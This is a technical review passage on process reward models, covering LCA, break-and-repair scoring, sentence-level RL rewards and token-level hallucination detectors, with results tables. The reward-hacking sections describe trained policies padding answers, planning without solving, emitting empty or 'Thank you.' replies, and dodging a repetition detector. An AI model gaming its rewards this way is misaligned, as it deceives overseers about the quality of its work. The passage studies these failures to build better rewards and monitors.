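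Constant weights are riskier at high temperatures. In the two-step case at a temperature of 1, the exact gradient raises the error score of the correct first step when more than 83% of solutions are wrong, while constant weights raise it when more than 58% are. At a temperature of 0.2, the threshold for constant weights is 99%, so using them looks much safer.

### Results with final answers as labels

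For the main comparison, Jia and colleagues trained several methods on the language model Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. LCA used about 445,000 Math-Shepherd solutions without their step labels. Three of the other methods build on rollouts in more elaborate ways. PQM learns to rank the steps of a solution, SCAN removes noise from the labels, and OmegaPRM is the binary-search method. The table gives F1 scores on ProcessBench, in percent.

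| Method | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCA | 65.7 | 48.7 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 40.2 |
| PQM | 55.7 | 43.9 | 28.5 | 24.5 | 38.1 |
| Implicit rewards (Yuan and colleagues) | 45.2 | 36.3 | 23.5 | 25.1 | 32.5 |
| OmegaPRM | 44.8 | 37.1 | 22.9 | 18.4 | 30.8 |
| SCAN | 60.6 | 33.9 | 15.0 | 6.8 | 29.1 |
| Math-Shepherd | 59.2 | 31.1 | 12.7 | 8.1 | 27.8 |

LCA has the best average, but PQM beats it on OlympiadBench, and both PQM and the implicit rewards beat it on Omni-MATH. On Omni-MATH, LCA accepted 85% of the sound solutions but located the first error in only 11% of the faulty ones, and Math-Shepherd located it in 4%. The training problems came from GSM8K and MATH, which may explain part of the drop on these harder problems.

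With the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, LCA was the best method on the three harder parts, so it may not be weak on hard problems in general. It lost only on GSM8K, where it scored 48.4 and the implicit rewards scored 54.8. Its average with this model was 37.6, and the next best was 30.9.

The comparison also slightly favours LCA. Jia and colleagues tried 20 temperatures for LCA and kept the one with the best F1 on the MATH part of ProcessBench. For the competitors that needed tuning on this part, they tuned only the cut-off between sound and faulty steps. This difference could matter because LCA leads PQM by only 2.1 points on the larger model.

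In a second test, the models each picked one of 8, 32 or 64 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. Averaged over the three models that wrote the solutions, LCA's picks were correct 55.2% of the time, compared with 54.2% for SCAN, 53.8% for Math-Shepherd, 52.0% for PQM and 49.6% for the implicit rewards. Taking the most common answer gave 50.2%. The order is quite different from that on ProcessBench, where SCAN and Math-Shepherd were the weakest. Their scores estimate the chance of eventual success, which at the end of a solution is the chance that the answer is right, so a rollout-trained model can be good at choosing solutions and still bad at locating errors.

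### Cleaner labels, noisier labels and other subjects

A correct final answer doesn't guarantee correct steps. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the right answer, 1/4, through an invalid step. Under the minimum rule, the solution's label of 1 implies that this step is correct.

To remove this problem, Jia and colleagues built a training set of 30,000 PRM800K solutions, half of which contained an error that people had found. They labeled each solution by whether it contained an error and discarded the error's position. Starting from Qwen3-4B, the softmax-weighted sum at a temperature of 0.2 reached the 64.3 mentioned above. This was close to the score of a model trained on the step labels, and better than the scores for averaging, attention pooling and their version of conjunctive pooling, which can't give long solutions a high error score.

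The result suggests that labels on whole solutions can contain nearly all the information a model needs to find first errors. But these labels required people to check the reasoning, so the experiment saves less work than the main one. A rater who has found the first error can write down its position with almost no extra work.

Jia and colleagues then put the noise back by replacing up to 20% of the sound solutions with faulty ones and keeping the label 1. The average F1 fell from 64.3 to 62.4, 62.4, 62.8 and 61.95 at 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% noise, so the amount of noise hardly seemed to matter. Real noise may be more harmful because it isn't random. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 always gives the right answer, so every solution with this step gets a 1, and a model would learn that the step is fine. Randomly chosen faulty solutions contain errors that also appear in training solutions labelled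 0, so the model can still learn that they are errors.

Outside mathematics, Jia and colleagues used MMLU-Pro-CoT, a set of worked answers to questions from 14 fields, including law, physics and health. They again derived each answer's label from the labels on its steps. LCA reached an F1 of 46.0, compared with 49.5 for a model trained on step labels. Both models raised far too many false alarms. LCA accepted only 33% of the sound answers, and the model trained on step labels accepted 36%.

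The best temperature was 1.0 in the main experiments, 0.2 on the PRM800K solutions and 0.03 on MMLU-Pro-CoT. Jia and colleagues found each value by comparing models on data with step labels, because labels on whole solutions can't show which model locates errors best. LCA therefore reduces the need for step labels but doesn't remove it. A developer without any would have to guess the temperature from a range in which the loss's penalty for the shortcut varies from heavy to almost none.

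### Solutions that correct themselves

Recent reasoning models often correct their own mistakes. If the delegates solution had continued with "Checking the product: 6 × 518,400 = 3,110,400", its final answer would be right and its label would be 1, even though step 3 is wrong. LCA's rule that errors never disappear doesn't fit such solutions. Jia and colleagues suggest converting each prefix into a graph of its claims, leaving out any that were retracted, and scoring the graph instead. They haven't tested the idea.

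Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, build repairs into the model. It predicts two probabilities for each step: the chance bₜ that the step breaks a sound line of reasoning, and the chance cₜ that it repairs a faulty one. The chance gₜ that the reasoning is sound after step t is then

gₜ = gₜ₋₁(1 − bₜ) + (1 − gₜ₋₁)cₜ, with g₀ = 1.

Suppose g is 0.1 after the wrong multiplication, and the checking step has a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.8. Then g becomes 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.815. Final answers supervise only the last value of g, and any available step labels supervise the others. If repairs are impossible, the last value is the product of all the (1 − bₜ), as in product pooling.

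Gan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on final-answer labels, on a fifth of PRM800K's step labels, or on both.

| Training | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|
| Final-answer label copied to every step | 37.6 |
| Break and repair, final answers only | 56.2 |
| Break and repair, step labels only | 58.3 |
| Model of the first error, both kinds of label | 46.3 |
| Break and repair, both kinds of label | 65.8 |

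Without any step labels, the break-and-repair model came within about two points of the same model trained on step labels, and combining step labels with final-answer labels worked better than using either alone. But the final-answer labels were unusually clean. A large reward model had ranked the solutions, and the dataset kept only those on which it was confident, which removes many right answers with bad reasoning. The 56.2 isn't comparable with LCA's 40.2, partly because of this filtering and partly because the underlying language models differ.

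Copying the final-answer label to every step did worst. With enough data, a model trained on copied labels learns how often a prefix leads to a correct answer, which is what soft rollout labels estimate. When Gan and colleagues used the models to choose among complete solutions instead, copying was almost as good as their method (73.9% against 74.4%).

Modeling repairs contributed little on ProcessBench. A version that fixed the repair probability at zero still scored 64.5, so most of the lead over the model of the first error must have other causes. This is expected because ProcessBench tests only whether the first error is found, and later repairs don't change which step that is. But in a search that builds solutions step by step, removing repairs lowered the score by 3.3 points.

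The label of a solution also has little influence on the early steps. Its influence is multiplied by |1 − bₜ − cₜ| at each step back from the end, and the median of 1 − bₜ − cₜ in the trained model was 0.09. At that rate, less than a thousandth of the influence is left after three steps. This resembles the shortcut in LCA, where the end of the solution is enough to explain the label, though Gan and colleagues describe it as selective propagation. Some of the influence evidently does reach earlier steps, because blocking it reduced the F1 from 65.8 to 61.8.

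### Models that write out their checks

The best recent result comes from a method without any pooling function. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) have a language model reason about a solution in writing, then output a label for each step and one for the final answer. The model earns a reward of 1 if the final label is right and 0 otherwise. It writes several assessments of each solution, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely, including their reasoning and step labels. Nothing checks the step labels, but the hope is that an assessment that finds the real error is also more likely to get the final label right.

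With only 3,200 labeled solutions, this method raised the ProcessBench F1 of Qwen3-4B-Thinking from 60.3 to 85.2. Fan and colleagues also retrained a similar 4B model on 197,000 solutions using the implicit rewards of Yuan and colleagues, and it reached 41.5. Two much larger models, GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude-4.7-Opus, scored about 79 when given only instructions, and OpenAI's older reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9.

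The labels mostly strengthened a skill that the model already had, since it scored 60.3 before training, far above LCA's 40.2. Written reasoning was essential to the improvement. When Fan and colleagues had a related model output only the labels, its F1 started at 47.5 and rose by just 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 points with reasoning. Training the same model to solve problems left its ProcessBench score slightly lower than before, so better mathematical ability doesn't explain the improvement.

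Fan and colleagues support the method with a lower bound from information theory. The information that the written reasoning contains about the step labels is at least

(uncertainty about the verdict before reasoning) − (uncertainty due to wrong verdicts) − (uncertainty about the verdict when all step labels are known).

If half of the solutions are faulty, the model's verdicts are 90% accurate, and the step labels fully determine the verdict, the bound is 1 − 0.47 − 0 = 0.53 bits. The bound can't exceed one bit, because a verdict is either yes or no. Locating the first error in a ten-step solution can take up to 3.5 bits, because there are 11 possibilities (any of the ten steps, or no error). A model could also satisfy the bound without examining any steps, by solving the problem itself and comparing the answers. The bound therefore can't explain why the model locates errors so well, which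 is probably due to how it already tends to check solutions.

A weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, did take such a shortcut. When Fan and colleagues trained it, its verdicts improved quickly, but its F1 on ProcessBench peaked early and then declined, much as in the collapse with maximum pooling. They suggest stopping training when verdict accuracy levels off and the written reasoning gets shorter, which requires no step labels.

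Two annotators with doctoral-level training checked 60 of the assessments by the version that had scored 77.7. It had located the first error correctly in 47 of them. Its explanation of the error was correct in 38 of those and wrong in the other nine.

The method helped less with agents, which use tools over many turns. For the thinking model, the share of first errors located rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%. An agent often fails because it skipped a necessary search or gathered too little evidence. There may then be no single faulty step to find, as with the answer about the Danube that leaves out Vienna.

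## Do sentence scores make better training rewards?

A score that locates errors can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning. This use is more demanding than the tests so far because the language model being trained (the policy) changes in response to the scores. If the scorer overrates some kind of sentence, the policy will learn to write more sentences of that kind.

### From a score to a training signal

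In the standard design, a response earns a single reward, which arrives at its last token. With sentence scores, each sentence earns its own reward at the last token of that sentence. Training converts these rewards into an advantage for every token. A positive advantage makes the token more likely after the same prefix, and a negative one makes it less likely. In the simplest version, the advantage of token t is

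Aₜ = (sum of all rewards from token t onwards) − V(t),

where V(t) is the sum that a second model, the value model, expected at that point.

Suppose a true sentence earns 0.5, a false one earns −0.5, and the value model predicts 0.3 for every sentence. The table applies these numbers to the Danube answer. In the last column, the same total of 0.5 comes as one reward at the end, and the value model predicts 0.9 throughout.

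| Sentence | Reward | Sum from here on | Expected sum | Advantage | Advantage with one final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Forest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Prague | −0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Black Sea | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.4 |

With sentence rewards, training lowers the chance of the Prague sentence most and raises the chance of the Black Sea sentence. Training with one final reward lowers the chance of all three equally. The Black Forest sentence has a negative advantage either way, because the sum includes the penalty for the error that follows it. Penalizing an early sentence makes sense if it leads the policy into a later mistake, but the Black Forest has nothing to do with Prague.

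Many algorithms therefore give later rewards less weight. If the calculation relies entirely on the value model's predictions for everything after the current sentence, the three advantages become 0.2, −0.8 and 0.2, as they should here. A good value model can also make up for missing sentence rewards. If it learns to predict a lower reward after a false sentence, a single final reward is enough to identify the Prague sentence, but learning this takes many responses.

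### Rewards from labels on parts of answers

The best-known early evidence for finer rewards comes from Wu and colleagues. Their first experiment changed only the timing of the reward. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue web texts that tend to provoke toxic language, and used an existing classifier called Perspective to rate toxicity from 0 to 1. In one version, the reward was 1 minus the toxicity of the finished text. In the other, each sentence earned

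toxicity of the text before the sentence − toxicity of the text including it.

If toxicity is 0 at the start, 0.1 after the first sentence and 0.7 after the second, the sentence rewards are −0.1 and −0.6. They add up to −0.7, while the single reward for the whole text is 0.3. The difference is always 1, so both versions rank texts in the same order, as long as training doesn't discount later rewards.

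The sentence rewards still worked much better. Toxicity, measured as the worst of four continuations, fell from 0.192 to 0.081 with sentence rewards and to 0.130 with the single reward. The texts also stayed more fluent. Their perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts a text, rose from 9.6 before training to 9.8 with sentence rewards and 11.8 with the single reward. Perspective supplied both the rewards and the final measurements, so the experiment shows that sentence rewards make a given score easier to optimise, but not that people would find the texts less toxic.

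In the second experiment, on QA-Feedback, Wu and colleagues trained separate reward models for the irrelevant, false and missing information that the workers had marked. The relevance model gives +1 or −1 to each part of a sentence, the factuality model gives +1 or −1 to each whole sentence, and the completeness model gives one score to the whole answer. They weighted these scores 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3 respectively, so a one-part sentence that is relevant but false earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2.

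They compared this with a single reward model trained on the same workers' preferences between whole answers. Both policies started from T5-large, a small language model, fine-tuned on 1,000 human-written answers.

| Training | Parts rated relevant | Sentences rated factual | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers only | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.053 |
| Plus preferences | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.101 |
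| Plus labels on errors | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |

The ratings in the table come from the reward models that trained the policy in the last row, which gives that policy an advantage. But human workers who checked answers to 200 test questions also found fewer errors of both kinds in its answers than in those of the policy trained on preferences. They judged its answers more complete in 19.5% of comparisons and less complete in 9.5%. They preferred its answers overall in 30.5% of comparisons and the other policy's in 24.5%, a gap that could be due to chance.

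This experiment changed what the rewards measured as well as their timing. The factuality model judged 77.8% of sentences correctly and the completeness model judged 70.9% of comparisons correctly, while the preference model did little better than guessing. A single final reward that combined the clearer factuality and completeness judgments might have produced part of the improvement. The results also depend on human labels for parts of answers, so they show what accurate sentence rewards can do but not whether those rewards can be learned from ratings of whole responses.

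### A sentence-level reward model trained on preferences

*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* presents a method for learning sentence rewards without such labels. The reward model produces a running score at a marker after each sentence. The change in that score, cᵢ, is the score for sentence i, and the model combines these changes into a score for the whole response using learned weights wᵢ. It computes a vector q for the whole response and a vector kᵢ for the prefix that ends with sentence i. The weight wᵢ is e^(q·kᵢ) divided by the sum of these exponentials over all prefixes. The weights are meant to be larger for prefixes that are closer in meaning to the complete response, which probably favours later sentences, since longer prefixes have more in common with the whole.

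In reinforcement learning, the method gives each sentence a reward at its last token equal to the sentence's weight times its score, wᵢcᵢ. The policy doesn't write the markers, so the method finds these tokens by matching character positions. Suppose the Danube sentences score 0.8, −1.4 and 0.5, with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The rewards are 0.16, −0.42 and 0.25, and the sums from each sentence onwards are −0.01, −0.17 and 0.25. A single final reward would give all three sentences −0.01. The third sentence, about the Black Sea, gains the most because its sum excludes the penalty for the error before it.

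Despite the paper's title, the preferences came from AI ratings. The training data was a version of the UltraFeedback dataset with 64,000 pairs of responses. The paper trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on these pairs, then used it to train a 3-billion-parameter policy on prompts from a different dataset.

On RewardBench, the sentence-level model scored 2.7 points higher than a response-level model overall and more than 4 points higher on reasoning. It was also better at choosing the best of several answers. A language model judged the trained policies' answers to the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval. The next table shows how often the judge preferred the policy trained on sentence rewards. The length-controlled figures correct for the tendency of such judges to favour longer answers.

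| Compared with | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 79.1% | 62.0% |
| Response-level reward model | 58.5% | 51.4% |
| Token-level reward model | 53.4% | 62.8% |
| Response-level model, score differences as sentence rewards | 76.5% | 59.5% |
| Sentence-level model, one final reward | 55.8% | 53.4% |

Most of the lead over the response-level model disappears after controlling for length. With 805 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is about 1.8 points, so 51.4% is indistinguishable from a tie. The last row is the cleanest test of sentence rewards, because both policies were trained with the same reward model and differed only in where the reward was placed. A small advantage may remain in that comparison.

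The choice of weights is also less clearly justified than the paper suggests. In a version without the sentence markers, a plain average of the running scores had a higher win rate against the response-level model than the learned weights did (57.6% vs. 54.9%). The learned weights were better only after correcting for length (52.2% vs. 49.8%), although the paper describes them as the best on both measures.

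The paper never compares its sentence scores with labels for individual sentences. The only direct evidence is one example, a three-sentence reply to a student considering dropping out. The model gives high scores to two pieces of practical advice and a low score to a complaint that school is dull. This is encouraging, but a model could get such an example right and still miss false claims.

Another example in the paper shows that the comparisons provide little information about accuracy. The prompt asks about unusual Christmas traditions. The answer from the policy trained with token rewards includes the claim that adults in England fill their own stockings, which the paper marks as false. The answer from the policy trained with sentence rewards includes the same claim, but the paper leaves it unmarked and calls this answer the most reliable.

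### Step rewards for simulated agents

One of the worst alternatives in the AlpacaEval comparison used an ordinary response-level model and rewarded each sentence by how much adding it changed the model's score. The model was trained only on complete responses, so its scores for unfinished ones can be misleading. The toxicity experiment also used score differences, but its scores came from a classifier trained on millions of human-rated texts.

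Differences had already caused problems outside language. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) applied multiple-instance learning to simulated agents. It treated an agent's path as a bag, the steps as instances, and the path's total reward as the bag's label, so the aggregation rule was a sum.

In one task, an agent earns rewards in a treasure zone only if it has already collected a key. The model sees the agent's position and action at each step, but not whether it has the key. A step's reward therefore depends on earlier steps, much as the truth of "It flows through Prague" depends on which river the earlier sentence named. Early and colleagues compared recurrent networks with a network that scores each step alone. The table gives the mean squared errors.

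| Model | Error on totals | Error on single steps |
|---|---|---|
| Scores each step alone | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| Predicts the total, then takes differences | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| Predicts step rewards using memory | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| The same, with direct access to the current step | 0.391 | 0.001 |

The model that took differences predicted the totals best, but its step rewards were hardly better than those of the model without memory. Early and colleagues suggest this is because the model never computes step rewards during training, so training can't improve them.

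The quality of the step rewards affected what agents learned. In a version of the game Lunar Lander, the agent had to land, stay on the pad for a while, then take off and hover. Only agents trained with the last model in the table reliably learned to hover. They did better than agents given the true rewards and the hidden information, perhaps because the model's learned versions of both were easier to learn from.

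A program generated all the ratings in these experiments as exact totals. To imitate careless raters, Early and colleagues swapped some ratings between paths. In most tests, when fewer than 30% of the ratings were wrong, the best model still did better than the model without memory did with perfect ratings. Real raters may be harder to learn from, because their mistakes aren't random and their ratings may not be totals.

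### Training with FRACTAL's scores

Makhija and colleagues more directly address whether ratings of whole responses can produce useful sentence rewards. They used FRACTAL's scores to train a small language model, T5-base, in the framework of Wu and colleagues.

A model trained with FRACTAL's step scores reached the right final answer on 24.2% of the PRM800K math test problems, compared with 18.9% for a model trained with a reward for the whole solution. This improvement is substantial given that the scorer's AUC-ROC was only 0.593. Weak scores may still help if every step gets one and the errors average out over many solutions.

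But the experiment can't show whether the scores helped by locating errors. Shuffling the step scores within each solution would have been a useful test. If accuracy had still risen, the improvement would have come from more frequent rewards, not from knowing which steps were wrong. Makhija and colleagues also report no variation between training runs for this experiment, although they report it for their sentence scores.

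The result on QA-Feedback is harder to interpret. Replacing the human relevance labels with FRACTAL's predictions gave a ROUGE score (overlap with a reference answer) of 43.2, compared with 42.8 for training on preferences. This difference is weak evidence of an improvement, because all four systems in the original study, including one trained only on written answers, scored within one point of each other.

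Makhija and colleagues also had the language model Claude 3 Opus judge which answer was more relevant. According to the printed figures, it chose the answer from the model trained on preferences for 62.7% of questions and the answer from the model trained with FRACTAL for 37.3%. The text describes FRACTAL as an improvement but mentions only ROUGE, so the two figures may have been swapped. If they are correct, FRACTAL made the answers less relevant, and relevance was the one quality its scores were meant to improve. That would be unsurprising, because its relevance scores on this dataset were barely better than guessing.

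Even a clear success would be hard to attribute to FRACTAL. It replaced only the relevance labels, so the rewards for factuality and completeness apparently still came from human labels. Makhija and colleagues expect that the implicit process rewards of Yuan and colleagues may work better in training, since FRACTAL ignores the order of the steps, but they didn't test the two methods against each other.

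### How a policy can exploit sentence rewards

A policy can raise its reward without improving its answers, which researchers call reward hacking. How training combines sentence scores determines which changes raise the reward. Suppose a scorer gives the three Danube sentences 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, and would give 0.9 to a sentence about Vienna or to the trivial sentence "The Danube is a river".

| Answer | Sum | Average | Minimum |
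|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.3 | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Prague corrected to Vienna | 2.6 | 0.87 | 0.8 |
| Trivial sentence added | 3.2 | 0.80 | 0.6 |
| Prague sentence dropped | 1.7 | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Only the Black Forest sentence | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

None of the three rules (sum, average or minimum) gives the corrected answer the highest reward. With a sum, adding the trivial sentence raises the reward more than correcting the error does. With an average or a minimum, the highest reward goes to the single sentence about the Black Forest, which omits the river's course. Giving bad sentences negative scores helps a little, but a sum still favours adding any sentence that is likely to score above zero.

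Wu and colleagues saw this happen when they removed the relevance reward. Answers became 76% longer, and the policy copied large parts of the Wikipedia passages. The factuality model still accepted 77% of the sentences, so each sentence added an average of 0.5 × (0.77 − 0.23) = 0.27 to the reward, and copying also raised the completeness score. The relevance model accepted only 25% of the parts of sentences. With the relevance reward in place, each part would have lowered the total by an average of 0.3 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.15, enough to cancel the gain from a sentence with two parts. The balance between the rewards therefore affects length even when nobody intends it to. Raising the weight of relevance from 0.2 to 0.4 shortened the average answer by about a third.

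### Rewarding the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) studied the problem in mathematics in *Stop Summation*. They trained a process reward model on PRM800K's human step labels, so it didn't have to learn step scores from labels of whole solutions. The model gives sound steps positive scores and faulty ones negative scores. With the usual sum of these scores, training collapsed after about 25 updates. By update 80, the policy's average score on five mathematics tests had dropped from 39.5% before training to about 30%.

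The policy learned to plan without ever solving the problem, as one response from the training run shows. It had three planning steps and six solution steps, some of them wrong. The step scores, summed from each step to the end, were 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82 for the planning steps and between −0.17 and −1.24 for the solution steps. Training therefore made planning more likely and solving less likely. It even discouraged the first solution step, which was sound and scored 0.90, because the negative scores of later errors outweighed that score.

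Cheng and colleagues replace the sum with the minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, and every later step gets 0. To implement this, they multiply each score by a weight before adding up as usual:

rᵢ* = rᵢ × e^(−rᵢ/T) / (e^(−r₁/T) + … + e^(−rₖ/T)).

This is the softmax-weighted sum again, with the largest weights on the lowest scores. Suppose the four steps of the delegates solution score 0.8, 0.6, −0.9 and −0.5. With T = 0.1, the weighted scores are about 0, 0, −0.88 and −0.01. Summing from each step to the end gives −0.89, −0.89, −0.89 and −0.01, compared with 0, −0.8, −1.4 and −0.5 for the unweighted scores.

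Taking the minimum prevents high early scores from adding up, but it loses much of the precision of step scores. The two correct steps before the wrong multiplication get the same value as the error, as they would with a single reward for the whole solution. Only the steps after the error get different values. Correct early steps can get credit only from other solutions in which no later step is wrong.

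The method still trained successfully. The next table gives the average accuracy on the five tests, using the best version saved during training. In the last column, the policy learned from step scores on all of the roughly 8,000 problems and from known final answers on a tenth of them.

| Policy | Before training | Final answers only | Step scores only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
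| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

Training with step scores alone did about as well as training with final answers, and on one test it reached the same accuracy in about 30% of the training steps. Most of the lead behind the 53.3% in the second row comes from AMC23, a test with only 40 problems, so the result is less impressive than it looks. On the other four tests, all three kinds of training average between 45.3% and 46.0%. For the other two policies, the advantage of combining both rewards doesn't depend on AMC23.

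Using the minimum delayed exploitation but did not prevent it. In every run with step scores alone, the policy eventually earned high scores without solving problems. In the run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this happened after 270 updates. The policies wrote replies such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the reward model, which reads from left to right, so its score for a harmless opening can't reflect that nothing follows. The minimum probably contributes too, since an answer with fewer steps has fewer chances of a low score.

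Averages caused a different problem. Training usually subtracts a baseline, so that a response counts as good only if it beats other responses to the same prompt. Cheng and colleagues tried subtracting the other responses' average reward per step from every step. If that average is 0.1 and two solutions each have a total reward of 0.6, a solution with three steps keeps 0.3, while one with six steps keeps nothing. The policy learned to write the whole solution as one step. A similar baseline for sentences could encourage a policy to join its claims with commas so that they receive a single score.

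Checking a tenth of the final answers kept training stable in the main experiments, but not when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores. The policy began to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. Training collapsed within five updates. They tried giving highly repetitive solutions no credit for the right answer, but the policy learned forms of repetition that their detector missed.

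### Dividing a reward among tokens

A safer approach may be to let a trusted checker set the total reward and decide only which parts of the response it should apply to. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) does this for several rewards at once. In one task, a policy writes database queries, and separate programs check whether the output has the right format, whether the query runs, and whether it returns the right result. GDPO, an existing method, computes an advantage for each of these rewards but applies each one equally to every token.

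The new method, MRTPO, uses the information behind each check. For a database query, this could be the required format, the database's error message or a correct reference query. The policy processes its own response twice, once with all this information in the prompt and once with the information for one check removed. At each token t, the method measures how much the policy's predictions differ between the two passes, giving a relevance score qₜ from 0 to 1. If the information for a check were a list of the cities on the Danube, the predictions would probably differ most at the word "Prague".

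The token's share of that reward's advantage is

wₜ = (1 − β) + β × qₜ/q̄,

where q̄ is the average relevance in the response and β is 0.5. A token with four times the average relevance gets a weight of 2.5, and an irrelevant one gets 0.5. The weights always average 1, and the reward still depends only on the checks. A policy therefore can't increase its reward by adding sentences that a scorer happens to like, although it can still exploit flaws in the checks themselves.

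The table compares the two methods. For tool calling, where a model chooses software functions and fills in their inputs, the table shows overall accuracy on the first of two groups of test cases.

| Task and policy | GDPO | MRTPO |
|---|---|---|
| Database queries, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 67.3% | 68.6% |
| Database queries, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 71.6% | 73.2% |
| Following instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 57.4% |
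| Following instructions, Qwen3-4B | 61.4% | 62.5% |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79.3% | 80.1% |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-3B | 82.4% | 82.6% |

The improvements are small but consistent. The clearest is on database queries with the 7B policy, where the gap is several times the variation between runs. MRTPO also learned faster. After ten updates on tool calling, the 1.5B policy trained with MRTPO used the required format in 97% of test cases, compared with 2% for GDPO. Each MRTPO update took 10% to 20% longer because of the extra readings.

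Zhai and colleagues shuffled the weights within each response, a kind of control that the FRACTAL experiment lacked. Accuracy on database queries fell from 73.2% to 71.0%, slightly below GDPO. The improvement therefore came from putting more weight on the right tokens. Using one set of weights for all the rewards gave 72.6%, so separate weights for each reward also helped.

They also checked the locations directly, using instructions whose relevant text is known. If an instruction requires a response to end with a certain phrase, that phrase should have high relevance. In one policy's responses, it made up 4% of the tokens and received 40% of the relevance. Unlike a sentence score, relevance can also shift to where missing text should have been. This often happened when a response violated an instruction. For example, when a response lacked quotation marks, the relevance shifted to its first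 word.

Some other recent methods give more weight to tokens at which the policy was uncertain, and one trains an additional model to judge tokens against each criterion in a list. CoRT, another method from 2026, also has the policy reread its response but removes all the criteria at once. In Zhai and colleagues' instruction-following tests, CoRT did slightly worse than GRPO, a standard method that gives every token the same advantage.

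Using MRTPO requires knowing what each check looked for, and a thumbs-down from a user doesn't include that information. Asking raters for a short reason might supply it, but Zhai and colleagues trained only with automatic checks.

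## Can sentence scores show an overseer where a response fails?

A score can help an overseer, whether a person or a program, with detection or localisation. Detection means recognising that a response is faulty, which is enough to block it or send it to a reviewer. Localisation means finding the faulty passage. For most detectors trained on response labels, researchers have tested only detection, even when the detector computes a score for every token.

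### Choosing the most suspicious tokens

Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025) introduce HaMI in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*. HaMI detects hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. They treat each answer as a bag and its tokens as instances. They save the language model's internal state at every token and have GPT-4.1 label the whole answer right or wrong. A small network then turns each internal state into an error score eᵢ, where 1 means faulty.

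For an answer of t tokens, HaMI averages the k highest error scores, with k = ⌊0.1t⌋ + 1. The loss compares a faulty answer with a sound one:

L(bag) = 1 − (top-k average in the faulty answer) + (top-k average in the sound answer).

If the two averages are 0.8 and 0.3, the loss is 0.5. Training raises the selected scores in the faulty answer and lowers those in the sound one. k is 2 for a ten-token answer and 51 for a 500-token answer. If the only error in the 500-token answer is a three-token name, training also raises the scores of at least 48 sound tokens.

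A smoothness term penalizes differences between neighbouring tokens:

L(smooth) = (eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁)².

A jump in score from 0.3 to 0.8 adds a penalty of 0.25, while the same rise in two equal steps adds 0.125. Penalizing jumps this way suits errors that span several tokens, but it also blurs where they start and end.

HaMI can also use other answers to the same question. The language model answers the question several times, and P is the share of these answers that agree in meaning with the one being tested. HaMI multiplies every internal state by 1 + P before scoring it. Since P is the same for every token in an answer, it can help detect a faulty answer but can't show where the fault is.

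Niu and colleagues trained HaMI on about 1,900 answers and tested it on about 400 for each of four question sets: TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions and the biomedical BioASQ. Across three language models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, its AUC-ROC for detecting wrong answers ranged from 0.765 to 0.883 without P and from 0.774 to 0.903 with P.

The only evidence about localisation is a figure with two example answers, in which the highest-scoring tokens are in or near the words that give the answer. The answers were also short, so there was little to locate. Their average length ranged from 10 to 17.5 tokens in the four cases for which Niu and colleagues report lengths. In the same four cases, a version that always read the last token had an AUC-ROC only 0.007 to 0.030 lower. The internal state at the last token reflects everything before it, so a detector can recognise a wrong answer without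 finding the wrong word.

### Pooling before scoring

Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, re-examined HaMI and proposed a simpler detector. It turns the internal state at each token into 256 features, keeps the highest value of each feature across the response, and combines these maxima into one score:

vⱼ = max(u₁ⱼ, …, uₜⱼ), z = w₁v₁ + … + w₂₅₆v₂₅₆.

They compared it with HaMI, feature averaging, and SAPLMA, an older detector that uses only the last token. The table gives the AUC-ROC for detection. The short-answer figures are averages over the four question sets. The long answers are up to 1,024 tokens and respond to prompts from the LongFact collection.

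| Detector | Short, 8B | Short, 12B | Short, 70B | Long, 8B | Long, 12B | Long, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token (SAPLMA) | 0.818 | 0.864 | 0.890 | 0.742 | 0.631 | 0.707 |
| HaMI without P | 0.825 | 0.870 | 0.876 | 0.818 | 0.716 | 0.783 |
| HaMI with P | 0.877 | 0.889 | 0.885 | 0.815 | 0.714 | 0.784 |
| Average of features | 0.847 | 0.882 | 0.879 | 0.851 | 0.728 | 0.742 |
| Maximum of features | 0.866 | 0.897 | 0.900 | 0.861 | 0.849 | 0.788 |

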